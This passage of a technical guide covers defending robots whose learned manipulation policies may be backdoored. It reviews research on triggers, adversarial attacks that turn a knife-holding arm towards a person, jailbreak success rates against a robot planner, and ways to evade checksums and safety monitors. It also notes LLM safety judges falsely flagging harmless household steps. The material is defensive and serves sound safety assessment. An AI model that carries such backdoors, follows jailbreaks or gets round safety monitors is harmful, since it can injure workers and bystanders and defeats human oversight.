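The same policy weights carry different risks on different robots. Suppose a company installs an altered policy on the bench arm and on a small arm with 4 kg of moving mass, a 0.5 kg payload and a top speed of 0.25 m/s. The contact formula for a blow to the chest gives 480 N for the bench arm and about 61 N for the small arm. The risk from a digital model also depends on its setting, since false medical advice is more dangerous in a clinic than in a computer game. But an assessor rating a chatbot mainly needs to know who uses it and what it has permission to do, while one rating a robot also needs to know its mass, speed and tools.

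Restoring a clean policy from a backup doesn't undo an injury that the compromised policy caused. CVSS 4.0 has a supplemental metric for recovery, but it only covers how a system's services recover. Some injuries heal in a few days, and some digital harm is permanent, such as the exposure of medical records. Still, production can resume after a long interruption, while permanent and fatal injuries can't be reversed, which is a reason to give them more weight.

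A compromised robot can cause harm before anyone can review its actions. A doctor can check a chatbot's advice before acting on it, but a part dropped at the bench reaches the floor in 0.43 s. Software is becoming more like robots in this respect as companies let agents make payments or delete files without approval. Some robots do allow review. For example, a radiographer approves the mammography robot's planned path. However, an altered policy could depart from the approved plan, so approval helps only if something independent of the policy also checks the movement.

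A robot can injure a bystander who has never given it an instruction, such as someone walking past the bench. A data breach can also harm people who have never used the system, and a parent who follows false medical advice can injure a child. But the parent has to act on the advice before the child is hurt, whereas a robot can injure anyone within reach. A fence that keeps people out removes most of this difference, but it also prevents the handover that the bench robot is there to do.

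A patch may require new safety validation. A replacement policy can take a different path or hold a part at a different angle, so the contact forces the company measured for the old policy may no longer apply. Medical and aircraft software also need careful testing after a change. CISA advises companies to assess the impact and risk of defensive measures before using them, which can conflict with Universal Robots' advice to update as soon as possible. Some robot fixes, such as turning off an unused Dashboard Server, don't affect movement and are much simpler than replacing a policy. If validation will take weeks, the company can keep the arm stopped or separated from people in the meantime.

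## Choose protection that does not rely on the policy

Once the ratings show which harms need reducing, the company has to choose protective measures. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, ranks eliminating a hazard, replacing it or engineering around it above relying on procedures and protective clothing. The same order suits a compromised policy, but the assessor should also check whether each measure would still work if someone had altered the policy to cause harm.

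### Remove the hazard

A lighter arm hits less hard. Halving the bench arm's moving mass to 10 kg reduces the calculated force on a hand trapped against the bench from 949 to 725 N. The force falls by less than half because it depends on the square root of the mass, and the 2 kg part weighs the same as before. Halving the speed would halve the force, but a lighter arm has the advantage that nobody can make it heavier by changing a setting.

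OSHA also lists rounded edges, padding and springs that limit force. Suppose the company covers the gripper with foam that has a stiffness of 25 N/mm, a third of the hand's. The foam and the hand compress together, and the force on the trapped hand falls to about 474 N. The foam has to compress by 19 mm to achieve this, so a thin layer would protect much less. Foam also doesn't protect the hand from a metal part that sticks out of it.

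The load an arm carries can do more harm than the arm itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. At the bench, the company can move the bin of unfinished parts behind a fixed panel, where the arm can't reach it whatever the policy commands. If the arm needs a blade for one task, the company can keep the blade at other times in a holder that only a person can unlock.

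### Put up a barrier

OSHA suggests asking whether the robot and the person have to share a workstation. If they don't, a fence that the arm can't reach over protects people from an altered policy as well as from an ordinary fault. A fence would end the direct handover at the bench, but the arm could put each part on a turntable set into the fence, and the worker could take it from the other side.

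Partial barriers also help. A clear screen at head height would keep the worker's face away from the arm and leave room for their hands underneath. Mechanical stops can prevent the arm from swinging towards a walkway. OSHA classes these stops as limiting devices, which stop the robot independently of its control program.

A badly placed barrier can create a new hazard. In one accident that OSHA describes, a robot pinned a worker between the back of its arm and a post that the accident report called a "safety pole".

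### Four ways to share a space

If people have to work within the arm's reach, safety functions must limit what it does there. The main methods are monitored standstill, hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

In a monitored standstill, the arm stops but its motors stay on, and a safety function checks for movement. If an altered policy commands the arm to move, the function stops the arm immediately, much like an emergency stop. OSHA notes that a company can't use this method alone, because it doesn't specify how the arm should move between stops. The method also may not cover the gripper, which the standard treats as separate from the robot, so the assessor has to check whether the gripper can still open during the standstill.

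With hand-guided control, a worker steers the arm while holding down a control, for example to lift a heavy box onto a truck. Letting go stops the arm. This protects against an altered policy if the control stops the motors directly, but not if it only sends the policy a request. It also protects bystanders less, because they aren't holding the control.

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as someone approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical setup in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm moves at full speed when both are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. OSHA says that if safety depends on a lower speed, a safety function must monitor that speed. Without that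 monitoring, an altered policy could keep the arm moving too fast despite a command to slow down.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. OSHA distinguishes robots that are physically incapable of hitting hard from robots that have sensors and safety functions to slow or stop them. An altered policy can't get around either protection by issuing different commands, but an intruder may be able to change the settings that the sensors and safety functions depend on.

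### Calculate the separation distance

The protective field has to be large enough for the arm to stop before a person reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) breaks the required distance down as follows:

*S*ₚ = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

- *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person.
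- *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, and *T*ₛ is the stopping time.
- *S*ₛ is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- *C* is how far someone can reach into the field before the sensor detects them.
- *Z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose someone walks towards the bench arm at 1.6 m/s. They cover 0.64 m in the 0.4 s the arm takes to react and stop. The arm moves 0.10 m before it starts braking and 0.15 m while it brakes. The total is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 m, before adding the allowances *C* and *Z*.

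The study sets *C* to 8 cm, for a sensor that can detect a hand, and allows 4 cm in total for measurement errors. With those values, the bench needs 1.01 m. A scanner near the floor detects legs, not hands, so *C* would have to cover an outstretched arm. The study assumes that people move at 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. Using that speed would reduce the bench's 0.89 m to 0.57 m, which is too little for someone walking up to the machine.

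An altered policy can also make the arm harder to stop by extending it or having it pick up a heavier load. If the stopping time rose to 0.5 s, the distance would rise from 0.89 to 1.31 m. The assessor should therefore use the arm's longest possible stopping time, not its usual one. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard includes safety functions that limit stopping time and distance. Manufacturers of robots without these functions must measure stops at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and extension.

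This separation also protects the worker from a falling part. If the bench arm drops a part while moving at full speed, the part lands 43 cm to the side, so someone 0.89 m away is out of its path unless it bounces or rolls.

### Why the handover needs force limiting

Reversing the same calculation gives the highest safe speed at a given distance, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). The table shows the results for the bench, again without allowances.

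| Distance between person and arm | Highest speed of the arm |
|---|---|
| 0.89 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.16 m or less | 0 |

The arm has to stop before the part reaches the worker's hand, because someone moving at 1.6 m/s can cover the last 16 cm before the safety system reacts. The arm can stop at the handover point while the worker stands back, then stay in a monitored standstill while the worker takes the part. But if the worker stays at the bench, the arm can't reach the handover point. To bring the part to the worker's hand, the company has to allow contact and limit its force.

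For a hand trapped against the bench, the contact formula gives a force of 140 N, the limit for lasting contact, at an arm speed of 0.147 m/s. If the company sets the speed limit at 0.14 m/s, the arm needs 6.4 s to cover the last 0.89 m, compared with 0.89 s at full speed. The slower approach is probably acceptable with one handover every 30 s. The motors must also not push harder than 140 N after the impact.

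Even at 0.14 m/s, the calculated force on a face trapped against the bench is 133 N, about twice the 65 N limit. OSHA advises preventing contact with the face, temples and throat, which is another reason to install the screen.

OSHA reports that companies commonly combine the two methods, running the arm fast when nobody is near and slowing it to a speed at which contact is acceptable when someone approaches. The policy must not decide when to switch. If it could turn off separation monitoring by announcing a handover, an altered policy could do so while the arm was moving at full speed. A safety controller should make the switch, and only after confirming that the arm has slowed.

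### What a Class I robot can and can't do

A manufacturer can also limit the hazard through the robot's design. ISO 10218-1:2025 limits Class I robots to 10 kg of moving mass, 50 N and 250 mm/s. Ferraro, Freda and Pera explain in *New standards for industrial robots* (2025) that these limits refer to what the arm can physically do. Setting a faster arm's speed limit to 250 mm/s doesn't make it Class I. The class is therefore useful against tampering, because an intruder who removes a software limit can't make the arm faster than its design allows.

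Suppose a Class I arm with 10 kg of moving mass did the work at the bench. If it trapped a hand at 250 mm/s while carrying the 2 kg part, the calculated initial force would be 181 N, after which the motors could press with at most 50 N. The initial force is above the limit for lasting contact but below the 280 N limit for brief contact.

Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 N is below the Mainz study's pain limit for every part of the body. But in the 2022 Korean tests, pain at the most sensitive site began at an average of 24 N, so a Class I arm could still hurt someone.

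The class also leaves out some of the most important hazards, including the gripper and what it holds. A force of 50 N is more than enough to push a blade into someone. OSHA warns that even a robot that can carry only 3 kg can do very dangerous work. If the arm is on a moving base, the mass of the base counts too, so most mobile robots are Class II.

Class I robots can also have less reliable safety functions. Ferraro and colleagues note that PL b can be achieved with a single unmonitored channel, so one fault could disable a function without anyone noticing. If the task needs a more reliable stop, the integrator has to add one. Putting a better function in series with the robot's own doesn't help, because the weaker one still limits the overall reliability.

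### Whether an intruder can change the limits

Protection that doesn't rely on the policy may still rely on software. *Cobots vs. Hackers* (Dodds, 2026) reports that Martin Olesen, a software product manager at Universal Robots, sees no reason today to fear that hackers could order the company's arms to strike workers. The stated reason is that independent safety functions keep stops and limits on speed and force in place even if someone compromises the main controller. Dodds doesn't report a test of this.

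In 2017, Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive showed that a remote attacker could change the safety settings of a Universal Robots arm and disable its emergency functions, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*. The attack combined six flaws. IOActive had warned the manufacturers it studied that January, but some ignored the warning, according to Help Net Security's *Hacked robots can be a deadly insider threat*. Rethink Robotics had fixed the flaws in its robots by the time IOActive published the details, but Universal Robots had not.

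The demonstration shows why a safety function's independence has to extend to its settings, although it doesn't show that today's arms have the same weakness. A safety function can run on its own processor and still enforce whatever limit someone last gave it. If an intruder raises the limit from 0.25 to 1.0 m/s, the function can work perfectly and still let the arm move four times as fast.

Olesen's argument is more convincing for a compromised policy, which normally only sends movement commands, than for a compromised controller. This does not hold if the computer that runs the policy also has permission to change the safety settings, so the company should remove that permission.

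According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires safety parameters to be protected against unauthorised changes and verified with checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings, so a different code means that the settings have changed. The standard also requires measures against corrupted, delayed or disguised messages between safety components.

These requirements would make an attack like the one in 2017 harder, but it is unclear whether they would have stopped it. A checksum is good at revealing accidental changes, but an intruder with enough access might calculate a new one or make the screen display the old one. The standard also doesn't apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025, and many of those will stay in use for years. Dodds reports that Universal Robots is working towards security level 1 for its newest software platform by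 2027, but that level protects only against accidental or casual misuse.

OSHA recommends comparing checksums as a quick way to check whether settings have changed since the last inspection. The company should keep the reference checksum somewhere the robot's network can't reach and read the current one directly from the safety controller. It should also measure the arm's actual speed and stopping time with separate instruments. Requiring someone to turn a physical key beside the robot before changing a limit would block a purely remote change, provided software can't bypass the key.

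Adjusting the safety fields automatically needs the same care. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes using records of where people stand to suggest new fields, then comparing them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. This could save space, but an attacker who altered the records might get a smaller field approved. Someone should check each proposed field against the separation formula before installing it.

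### Measures for harm within limits

A robot can stay within its speed and force limits and still cause harm, such as by dropping a part or using the wrong one. The company needs measures that fit the task.

| Harm | Possible measure | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Part falls on a foot | Tray with raised edges under the arm's path | Shape of the tray |
| Gripper opens in the wrong place | Switch that lets it open only above a fixture | Wiring outside the policy's control |
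| Worker grips a sharp, unfinished part | Slot that only a finished part fits through | Shape of the slot |
| Loose screw reaches a customer | Torque check before the product can move on | Separate instrument |
| Robot leaves a knife near a child | Locked drawer | Lock that the robot can't open |
| Robot prepares the wrong drug | Cabinet that releases only the prescribed vial | Separate computer and the prescription |

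A fixture is a holder that keeps a part in a known position. If the bench arm puts each part into a fixture, a switch under the part can detect it and allow the gripper to open. The switch should control the gripper's air or power supply directly, because an altered policy can ignore a switch that only sends it a signal. The gripper must also stay closed when it loses its supply, and someone must be able to open it by hand if it closes on a finger.

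A direct handover has no fixture, so the interlock needs different conditions. It could allow the gripper to open only when the arm is above a shelf and a force sensor detects that the worker is pulling on the part. An altered policy might produce the same force reading by pressing the part against something, but the part would then fall only as far as the shelf.

Product checks also have to be independent of the policy. A camera that uses the same altered model as the robot could approve the robot's mistakes. A scale or gauge is harder to fool, but it checks only one property, so a part of the right weight can still have a sharp edge. A failed check should also stop the product from moving on, because a warning light is easy to miss after thousands of good parts.

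Protective gear is usually the last option to consider, but it can be a good choice for some of these harms. Safety shoes protect toes from a falling part whatever the policy does, and OSHA notes that protective gear is sometimes the best protection against heat. The gear works only if people wear it, so it suits trained workers better than visitors or patients.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many safety functions respond to a problem by stopping the arm. Before relying on a stop, the assessor has to work out how it would affect the people and objects the arm is touching. The safe state, which is the condition the robot should enter when something goes wrong, can differ for each step of a task.

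| Situation | Why an ordinary stop can hurt | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| The arm has pinned a worker | It may keep pressing, or its brakes may hold it in place | Release the pressure, then let people move the arm by hand |
| The arm is holding up a load | The load falls if the gripper or the arm loses power | Keep the gripper closed and the arm in place, clear the area, then lower the load |
| The arm is supporting a patient | The patient falls if it goes limp, or is trapped if it stays rigid | Keep supporting the patient until staff take over, then release by hand |
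| The robot is operating on a patient | An instrument left in place, or pulled out, may tear tissue | Turn off the cutting current and follow a plan the surgeon chose for that step |

If the robot pins a worker, it could back away a few centimetres along the path it just took, since that space was free a moment ago. A safety controller should command this movement at low force, because an altered policy could push the arm further into the worker. If the power is off, rescuers need a way to release the brakes and move the arm by hand. They also need to know which way it will move, since a raised arm can drop onto the person when its brakes release. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers loss of power, holding position, and movement without drive power.

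A robot holding a suspended load should keep holding it, because releasing it could crush someone underneath. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires the arm to stay in a safe position if the power fails. The gripper needs its own protection, such as the load-holding function Ferraro and colleagues describe, which is built to PL d and works independently of the robot's stop. If the arm has pinned someone while carrying a load, rescuers may have to support the load before they move the arm.

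Robots that handle patients need the most specific safety plans. The mammography robot's arms may be carrying part of a patient's weight, so they should keep supporting her until a radiographer can take over. This requires backup power or brakes, and a force limit that doesn't depend on the policy. In surgery, holding still can be harmful if the patient breathes while an instrument is gripping tissue. Pulling the instrument out may be worse, so a clinician has to choose the safe state for each step before the operation. The industrial standards don't cover these cases because they exclude medical robots.

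The assessor should test each safe state by cutting the power, the network connection and the policy's commands separately, using a dummy in place of a person. Entering the state repeatedly should also be safe, because an altered policy could trigger one stop after another. Bonaci and colleagues triggered repeated stops in their attack on RAVEN II.

Restarting the robot should require a separate decision. OSHA describes a worker who cleaned a sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the arm struck the worker. A restart interlock keeps the arm stopped after a signal returns, until someone resets it. The person who resets it should be able to see the whole area, and the reset button should be out of reach of anyone inside it.

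## Test the policy for hidden changes and monitor it in use

An altered policy can cause some injuries even with barriers and safety functions, for example by handing over the wrong part at a permitted speed. A company can lower the remaining risk by testing the policy for alterations before the robot goes into service and monitoring for them while it works.

### Why task success is the wrong measure

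A robot can fail its task harmlessly or injure someone while completing it. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured task success and safety separately in simulation. When the researchers attacked the Baku policy as it put an apple on a plate, the arm broke a safety rule in 70% of trials, but the task success rate changed by only 20%. When they attacked ACT as it placed a cup on a plate, the success rate changed by 100%, presumably to zero, but the arm broke a safety rule in only 20% of trials. Anyone who looked only at task success would have thought the second attack was more dangerous.

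*ANNIE* has three levels of violation, with three simulated scenarios for each.

| Level | Violation | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An arm with a dangerous tool comes too close to a person | Cutting an apple, opening canned food, opening a box with scissors |
| Dangerous | The arm or an object moves too fast, or the gripper opens early | Placing a cup, a fork or an apple |
| Risky | The robot hits an object it should not touch, with nobody nearby | Putting a sponge in a sink, pouring wine, taking a coffee |

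The researchers generated 2,400 sequences of images and actions to develop and test their attacks. They report average success rates of 52% for critical violations, 67% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones, but averaging their published results for the individual scenarios gives 72%, 52% and 50%. They don't explain the difference, which is largest for critical violations, the level that involves knives. Each scenario had only 20 test sequences, so these rates are approximate.

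The attacks used adversarial camera images and did not alter the policies themselves, so the success rates don't measure what a backdoor could do. The measurements are still useful for testing a suspect policy, because a simulator can record the distance between a knife and a person regardless of what made the arm move.

In a physical test, a UR3 arm holding a knife was supposed to cut an apple. In four of ten trials, it turned towards a nearby person and approached them. The researchers had used recorded images to calculate how the arm would move under attack, then replayed those movements on the arm, so the test doesn't show that the attack would work live.

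### How closely the levels follow ISO/TS 15066

Huang and colleagues' safety rules follow ISO/TS 15066 only loosely, although they write that all the rules come from it. They base the critical level on the monitored standstill, but their rule checks whether the tool stays a fixed distance from the person. Speed and separation monitoring would adjust that distance to the speeds of the tool and the person. The risky level mostly covers damage to equipment, whereas the specification covers contact with people.

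The most important omission from the rules is force. The bench arm can exceed the force limit for a trapped hand even at 0.25 m/s. If its gripper holds no dangerous tool and its speed stays below the threshold, it might do so without breaking any of the rules that protect people. The rule about early release does cover falling objects, which the force limits leave out.

The levels also don't measure how bad an injury would be. A heavy part that falls on someone's head ranks below a knife that comes slightly too close. An assessor can use the levels to decide what to record in a test, but should still grade each injury from 1 to 4.

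### Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models accept harmful instructions. Its 18 categories of consequence come from the industrial robot standards, accident reports and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Six categories cover collisions, excessive force, unsafe motion and crushing. The others include secret recording, theft and blocking a public road.

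The test pairs each picture with one harmless and one harmful instruction, such as handing over an object gently or with excessive force, so a model that refuses everything cannot score well. Across 590 pictures, the five models tested refused 88.4% to 98.3% of harmful instructions and accepted 94.9% to 99.5% of harmless ones. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the only one of the five made for robots, refused harmful instructions least often.

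The researchers then tried four jailbreaks on that model. The most effective succeeded 74.07% of the time across all the pictures and defences, and the next about 48.5%. Without a defence, the model resisted an average of 52.5% of the attacks on the 90 pictures made for the benchmark. A safety prompt raised this to 56.7%, and a system called RoboGuard to 65%. Even with these defences, the most effective jailbreak worked at least 93% of the time on those pictures.

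The models only answered "okay" or "deny" to a still picture, and no robot moved. The test also can't show that a planner has no backdoor. It could refuse every harmful request and still turn a harmless one into a harmful plan, as the MuTRAP planner did when asked to serve an apple. *RoboJailBench* is more useful for checking whether an update has made a planner more likely to accept harmful requests.

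### What an acceptance test can show

Suppose a company runs 300 trials, none of which would have hurt anyone. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but only under the conditions it tested.

That is a weak guarantee for the bench, where a 1% rate would mean almost ten harmful handovers in a shift of 960. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million harmless trials, which would take nearly three years at one every 30 s.

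Hidden triggers weaken the result further. If a trigger appears in one scene in 1,000 and works 90% of the time, each trial has a 0.09% chance of revealing it. The probability that none of 300 trials reveals it is (1 − 0.0009)³⁰⁰, or about 76%. About 3,300 trials would give a 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once, but would take 28 hours of handovers.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger by choosing the scenes. Suppose they collect 200 objects that people might leave near the bench and run three trials with each, which takes five hours. If one of the objects is a trigger that works 90% of the time, the chance of missing it is 0.1%. Testing every pair of objects once would take about a week. The testers should also vary the wording of instructions and the arm's starting position, since either can be a trigger.

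In each trial, testers should record how close the arm came to a dummy, how fast it moved, what it was holding and where the gripper opened. A force sensor in the dummy's hand can measure contact. A trial should pass only if both these measurements and the task result are acceptable.

### Checks before the policy goes into service

Since tests can miss a backdoor, the company also needs provenance records for its demonstrations and weights. For each demonstration, the records should include who recorded it and who has edited it since. For the weights, they should include the pretrained model, the training datasets and who ran the training. If a contributor later turns out to be untrustworthy, the company can then retrain without that person's demonstrations.

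Such records can be hard to get. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that services that adapt a policy to a customer's task may accept outside data. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that the people who use VLAs can't audit how developers built them. A buyer can still make the records a condition of the contract.

The records also have to cover data the robot collects during use. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system may store the result of an attack as legitimate experience. If the bench policy learns from its own logs, a run in which an attack made it drop a part could become a training example.

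Signed updates protect the policy on its way to the robot. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with the matching public key before installing it. The check fails if someone has changed the file since it was signed. The signature has to cover the policy's weights as well as the robot's ordinary software.

The company can also compare the policy with one it trusts, perhaps trained only on demonstrations by its own staff. Both policies process the same recorded camera images, and a program compares their commands without moving an arm. At 50 to 300 ms per image, a policy can process a million images in 14 to 83 hours. Two clean policies will sometimes disagree, so the company first needs to measure how much they normally differ. A command to open the gripper in mid-air is easier to spot than a slightly different path. If both policies started from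 the same pretrained model, they may share a backdoor that the comparison would not reveal.

### Monitoring the policy while it works

*TMT* describes a monitor that looks for signs of a backdoor inside a VLA. The VLA turns each image and instruction into a set of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The monitor learns from harmless runs what the numbers normally look like at the start and how each layer normally changes them. It raises an alarm if either is unusual, and can do so without being given the trigger.

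The developers tested the monitor in simulation against three published attacks. For the "new" tasks in the table, they trained it on harmless runs from three tasks and tested it on seven others. For the "familiar" tasks, they trained it on every task. The delay is the average number of times the policy produced new commands between the trigger appearing and the alarm.

| Altered behaviour | Tasks | Attacks detected | Harmless runs with a false alarm | Delay |
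|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm goes off course | New | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| Arm goes off course | Familiar | 100% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Arm takes the wrong object | New | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| Arm takes the wrong object | Familiar | 95.4% | 0.6% | 3.12 |
| Gripper opens too early | New | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |
| Gripper opens too early | Familiar | 100% | 1.25% | 2.43 |

The delay matters most when the gripper opens early. If each set of commands covers half a second, a delay of 5.68 sets is about 2.8 s, while a part dropped at the bench lands in 0.43 s. The alarm could still come in time if the trigger appeared well before the release, but the company can't rely on that.

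The results for new tasks also depend on an earlier suspicious run on a familiar task, which the monitor uses to choose which layer to watch. Without that layer, it detected only 0.57% of wrong-object attacks and 15.2% of early releases on new tasks. A robot first attacked during a new task would therefore have much less protection, so the monitor is better suited to the bench, where the task stays the same, than to a home.

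On a physical WidowX arm, the monitor detected every wrong-object attack and raised no false alarms on two new tasks, with 30 runs per task. That is encouraging, but with only 60 harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. An older, general method for spotting unusual data did equally well.

Other defences try to find the trigger in the camera image. Fu and colleagues look for a small area with an unusual effect on the policy, and report that this makes attacks less successful while preserving normal performance. In *TMT*'s comparison, the method detected every off-course attack on new tasks but only 18% of wrong-object attacks, and it raised false alarms in 51% of harmless runs. The developers of a competing monitor ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. Li and colleagues replace suspicious areas of the image with a reconstruction,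 much like the image cleaning that failed to stop one attack in five on the industrial arms.

*TMT* also describes a way to repair an altered policy. A copy of the policy learns to respond to scenes with the trigger as it would to the same scenes without the trigger. With the trigger present, success at the ordinary task rose from less than 1% to 92–96%, and performance without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. This repair works much better than ordinary retraining, but someone has to find the trigger first.

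The monitor needs access to the policy's internal numbers and runs that the company can trust to be harmless. If the policy runs on a supplier's cloud server, the supplier would have to install the monitor.

### Checking a plan step by step

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge the planner's instructions one action at a time. The model receives information only about the objects involved in the plan. After each harmless action, a second request to the model updates a record of where everything is. If the model judges an action harmful, the robot stops.

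The record is meant to catch harm that depends on several steps, such as putting medicine in a box and then throwing the box away. The researchers hid these steps in a plan for serving coffee, and a UR5e arm carried out the plan and put the medicine in the bin. This shows that a robot can follow such a plan, but it does not show that the judge would stop it.

The researchers tested the judges by adding 91 harmful behaviours to ordinary household plans. The table compares judging the whole plan at once with judging it step by step.

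| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were correct, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

Step-by-step checking made these three judges too cautious. They flagged the robot for walking up to a bin or throwing away clean towels. Three other models caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when they judged the whole plan, and did better when they checked each step. All six models are now old, so a company should test its own judge both ways. PROTEA co-developer Shiqi Zhang calls it "reasonably accurate", according to Popular Science. That seems fair for the share of harmful plans it catches, but almost a third of Grok-3-mini's step-by-step alarms were false.

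A larger share of alarms would be false in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless. If half the test plans were harmful, the results imply that Grok-3-mini, judging step by step, raises false alarms on about 43% of harmless plans, and GPT-OSS-120B, judging whole plans, on about 3%. For a robot that carries out 20 plans a day, that would mean eight or nine false alarms a day with Grok-3-mini and about two every three days with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges were worst at recognising the loss of important items, such as keys and wallets, so they may also miss discarded medicine.

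PROTEA also needs an uncompromised judge and an accurate description of the room. Liu and colleagues warn that a mistaken safety checker can make a dangerous action appear certified as safe. The judge should therefore be a different model from the planner and receive its updates through a separate channel.

### What each check would miss

| Check | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
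| Provenance records | Data or weights from an unknown source | Harmful demonstrations from a trusted contributor |
| Signed updates | A file that someone changed on its way to the robot | Changes made before the supplier signed the file |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | Different commands in the same scene | Triggers that aren't in the recorded scenes |
| TMT | Unusual activity inside the policy when a trigger appears | Harmful behaviour that needs no trigger, or a harmful instruction from the planner |
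| PROTEA | Harmful steps in a plan | Harmful movements during a harmless step |

At the bench, for example, PROTEA would approve the instruction "hand over the part" even if the policy then dropped the part. TMT might detect the altered policy, but it could miss an altered planner that instructed a clean policy to pick up the wrong part.

### What false alarms cost

The industrial arms that Zhang and colleagues tested completed about 30 cycles in ten minutes. At that pace, an arm would complete about 4,320 cycles in 24 hours. The table applies three of TMT's false-alarm rates to such an arm, assuming that each cycle counts as one run and that someone needs five minutes to check the robot after an alarm.

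| Harmless cycles with a false alarm | False alarms in 4,320 cycles | Production lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57% | 25 | 8% |
| 1.25% | 54 | 16% |
| 8.57% | 370 | 56% |

To average one false alarm a day, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02%. The company could check this by running the monitor for three days. If about 13,000 harmless cycles passed without an alarm, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was low enough.

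Frequent false alarms also make real ones easier to dismiss. If a trigger appears once in 100,000 cycles, a monitor with a 0.57% false-alarm rate raises about 570 false alarms for every attack. Workers would soon learn to press reset without checking the cause. Each stop also brings someone within reach of the arm.

A less disruptive response to an alarm is to slow the arm and save the camera images for someone to check later. At 0.14 m/s, a handover at the bench takes about 5.5 s longer, so even 370 false alarms a day would add only 34 minutes. A safety function, not the policy, should enforce the lower speed, and the bench still needs the shelf under the arm's path in case the gripper opens.

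## Assign responsibilities and prepare for a suspected compromise

When a monitor raises an alarm or a robot hurts someone, people need to know who can stop the other robots, who holds a clean copy of the policy and who must tell the authorities. Several companies usually share these duties, and neither the standards nor the law assigns all of them.

### Who assesses what

Under ISO 10218, the robot maker assesses the arm (Part 1), and the integrator assesses the finished application (Part 2). Part 2 counts the task program and the workpieces as part of the application (ISO, 2025). A manipulation policy does the job of a task program, so the integrator should assess it even if another company supplied it.

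Each part requires a cyber threat assessment, in clause 5.1.16 for the robot and clause 5.2.16 for the application. Hartmann and colleagues describe both clauses mainly in terms of unauthorised access, so an integrator could complete the assessment without considering a policy that was already compromised when it arrived. The list of threats should therefore include altered demonstrations and altered pretrained models.

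ISO says the standard is for robot makers, integrators and safety authorities, and that it also affects employers, workers and service companies. Neither list includes suppliers of manipulation policies.

| Party | What it normally assesses | What to add for a compromised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm, its controller and its safety functions | Whether the computer that runs the policy can change the safety settings |
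| Integrator | The whole application, including tools, parts and contact with people | Everything the arm can reach and lift |
| Employer | Its own workplace and any changes to the work | Who can edit demonstrations and approve updates |
| Policy supplier | Whatever its contract requires | Where the demonstrations and pretrained weights came from |

The employer should also get security information from the robot maker and the integrator. The robot maker's handbook must describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and the measures the employer must organise. The integrator's handbook must cover protections such as firewalls, recovery plans and the updates the employer needs to install. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* recommends that employers read the "Information for Use" section of Part 2, which lists everything the integrator must provide.

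The company with the bench arm has more than one of these roles. It adapted a free model with its own demonstrations, so it is partly its own policy supplier. If it also built the workplace for its own use, EU law treats it as the manufacturer.

### Robots outside the standard

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that are closed to the public and have only working adults present. This excludes home robots and robots that treat patients. Laboratory automation doesn't count as medical, so Part 2 can apply to an arm that sorts blood samples in a hospital laboratory, but not to one that lifts a patient.

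An assessor can use Part 2 for a factory humanoid's arm work, but Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of a moving base. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until ISO publishes it, the assessor has to treat walking and falling as separate hazards and agree on tests with the manufacturer.

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as mobile servants in homes. IEC 80601-2-77 covers surgical robots, and IEC 80601-2-78 covers rehabilitation robots. Makers of medical devices also use ISO 14971, a risk management standard that includes security risks. None of these standards deals specifically with backdoors in a learned policy, so the assessor has to add backdoors to the hazard list.

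### What the law covers in December 2026

| Law | When it applies | Is a deliberately altered policy covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Directive | Until 19 January 2027 | Not explicitly |
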